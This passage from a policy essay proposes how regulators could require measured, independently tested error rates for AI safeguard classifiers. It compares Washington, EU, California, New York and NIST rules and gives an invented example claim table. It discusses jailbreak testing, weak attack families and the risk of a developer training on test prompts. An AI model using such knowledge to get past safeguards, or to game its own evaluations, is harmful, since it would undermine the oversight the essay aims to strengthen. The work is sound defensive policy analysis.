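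This is close to the legal requirement that Microsoft's president had asked for. It also addresses two common complaints by letting the vendor choose the type of interface and not requiring it to disclose proprietary data or provide access in a way that raises the risk of cyberattacks. A companion section, the Revised Code of Washington's *Testing* (2020), requires agencies to test the service in operational conditions before they use it for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on people.

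A safeguard version of Washington's law would need several changes. The law lets the vendor choose the interface. This is harmless if the interface returns scores, but a developer could offer one that returns only "allowed" or "blocked", and the tester could then measure only one operating point. The law also doesn't say who should run or pay for the tests, so testing depends on someone with the money and skill choosing to do it, and nobody is required to publish the results.

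The biggest problem is a clause, meant to be fair to vendors, under which a vendor that has to correct a difference must receive the test's method and data in enough detail for "full reproduction". A face recognition vendor can use these to find out what went wrong. But a developer that received every prompt could train its safeguard classifier on them, and the test would no longer show how the classifier handles prompts it hasn't seen. The tester could instead hand over a random sample of the failures and keep the rest for the retest, so that the developer would have to correct the underlying weakness to do well on the unseen prompts.

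### What current AI rules require

The main rules for advanced AI models mostly require developers to describe their safeguards and how they assessed them. None of the four texts in this table sets a maximum error rate or requires developers to report a safeguard classifier's false positive and false negative rates.

| Text | On safeguards | On outside testing | On error rates | Who sees the results |
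|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | They must withstand attacks such as jailbreaking | Required, with exceptions | Not specified | The EU's AI Office; the public may get a summary |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Developer describes its measures and assessments | Developer describes how far it used third parties | Not specified | The public, with redactions |
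| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Much as in California | Much as in California | Not specified | The public, with redactions |
| NIST's draft on benchmark tests (2026) | Not its main subject | Voluntary | Advises reporting uncertainty | Whoever the evaluator chooses |

The EU code comes closest to requiring an independent test. Developers that sign it agree to have qualified outside evaluators examine models that could pose large-scale risks. They may skip this if the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if they have searched for suitable evaluators and found none. The AI Office receives a detailed report, but developers can remove sensitive material from what they publish. An evaluator could satisfy the code by reporting that experts failed to find a universal jailbreak, without counting how many harmless requests the filter blocked.

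California's law applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish the results of their catastrophic risk assessments and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part, so a developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. California can therefore act against such statements much as the FTC did against IntelliVision, but it has no NIST ranking to compare them with.

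New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. It largely follows California's law, with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents.

NIST's draft guidance, released in January 2026, covers how to choose a benchmark for a language model, run it and report the results. It is the only one of the four that goes into the statistics of a test, but it is voluntary.

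A 2026 Virginia law ordered a legislative commission to study frameworks for "independent verification organizations" that would assess AI models, with a report due on November 1, according to Williams Mullen's *General Assembly Hot Topic Bills* (2026). State rules may meet federal resistance. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reported that the FTC, in a proposed policy statement, warned that companies risk deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" AI outputs to comply with certain state laws. This objection would apply less to a rule that requires companies to measure and disclose error rates than to one that requires them to change a model's outputs.

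### Rewriting a vague claim

Regulators now typically receive claims like Anthropic's statement that Fable's safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any previously deployed model. A checkable claim might look like the one below. The developer and all the figures are invented, and the ranges are 95% intervals.

| Part of the claim | Statement |
|---|---|
| Version | Classifier 4.2 with main model 7, as sold to ordinary customers |
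| Threshold | The setting in production since January 10, 2027, under a published version label |
| Harmless use | Flagged 66 of 60,000 everyday prompts, 10,000 in each of six languages: 0.11% (0.09% to 0.14%) |
| Harmful use | Missed 90 of 3,000 new requests for help on the common list of forbidden help: 3.0% (2.4% to 3.7%) |
| Languages | False flags ranged from 0.04% in English to 0.24% in Tamil; the highest miss rate was 6.0%, in Swahili (4.2% to 8.4%) |
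| Professions | Flagged 60 of 3,000 harmless requests from working biologists: 2.0% (1.6% to 2.6%) |
| Known attacks | Missed 70 of 500 in the worst of 12 attack families: 14% (11% to 17%) |
| Expert attack | Six people who had each broken an earlier model spent 600 hours and $20,000 on prompts, using ordinary accounts without access to scores, and found no universal jailbreak |
| Comparison | The developer's previous classifier, set to flag the same 0.11% of harmless prompts, missed 213 of the 3,000 harmful ones: 7.1% (6.2% to 8.1%) |
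| Tester and date | A public laboratory that chose the prompts and controls publication; February 2027 |

From these figures, a regulator can say that the new classifier misses fewer than half as many harmful requests as the old one at the same false positive rate. The regulator can't extend that claim to "any previously deployed model", because the laboratory didn't test any other company's filter. By the rule of 3, the expert attack suggests that people like these six would need more than about 200 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak, but a more skilled attacker might still find one in a weekend.

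The lines of the table that look worst for the classifier are probably the most useful to a regulator, because a developer is unlikely to volunteer them. A biologist is about 18 times as likely as an everyday user to have a harmless request flagged, and an attacker who knows the weakest attack family gets past the classifier about once in seven tries. A regulator can obtain both figures by requiring the whole table, and can repeat the test for any line it doubts. The intervals assume independent prompts, so if each biologist contributed dozens of requests, the laboratory should use the bootstrap and report wider intervals.

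### Objections to requiring this

If a prompt costs 5 cents to run, a harmful request costs $20 to write and an expert charges $200 an hour, the test above would cost roughly $200,000, which is less than developers might suggest. That excludes pay for the biologists and the laboratory's own staff. Nearly all of the $200,000 would go on people rather than computing. A company with billions in revenue can afford that for each major version, but a start-up may not be able to. A regulator could exempt small developers, as California does for its main duties, or test them at public expense. It could also collect a fee from large developers and choose the laboratory itself, so that the laboratory doesn't depend on pleasing the company it tests.

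Developers will also say that the results help attackers. The table doesn't name the weakest attack family, and the laboratory could report that name only to the developer and the regulator. The FTC's order against IntelliVision requires the company to keep its test records, including unfavourable ones, and produce them within ten days of a written request. A developer could keep the successful jailbreaks on the same terms. The line about languages is harder to protect, since anyone who reads it knows to try Swahili. The laboratory could delay publishing that line for a few months while the developer retrains the classifier, but leaving it out permanently would hide the problem from Swahili speakers too.

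Trade secrets are a weaker objection. NIST has tested hundreds of face recognition algorithms without seeing their source code, and Washington's law gives testers access without giving them proprietary data. Error rates show how well a classifier works, and they are commercially sensitive only because a poor result may reduce sales. The threshold could be a real secret, but the version label identifies it without giving its value.

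The objection about premature standards is more serious. The UK's AI Security Institute has called the science too young for certification, and Virginia's law shows how quickly a fixed rule can become outdated. The law named NIST's Face Recognition Vendor Test, which NIST divided and renamed the following year. The law's 98% minimum was also easy to meet with good photographs. The best algorithm in NIST's 2019 verification results already missed only 0.41% of true mugshot pairs, about a fifth of what the law allowed. A minimum for safeguards could be out of date in months, and developers might work towards the official number and neglect attacks the test left out.

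Publishing measurements doesn't require anyone to decide what counts as safe. A law could require both error rates at the production threshold, results by group, and an expert attack with a stated budget. It could leave the prompts and attack families to an agency that revises them every year. The agency would still have to define forbidden help, and its first definitions would contain mistakes. But a flawed measurement is easier to correct than a flawed pass mark, because changing a measurement doesn't force any product off the market.

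After a few rounds, the regulator would know which error rates careful developers can reach, and could set a minimum standard with some confidence that it was achievable. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard already works roughly this way, since it requires only defences that are publicly known. For the most dangerous kinds of help, a government may not want to wait, and could meanwhile ban the sale of systems that fail against published jailbreaks. Developers would have little reason to object that the science is immature, because anyone can look up these attacks.
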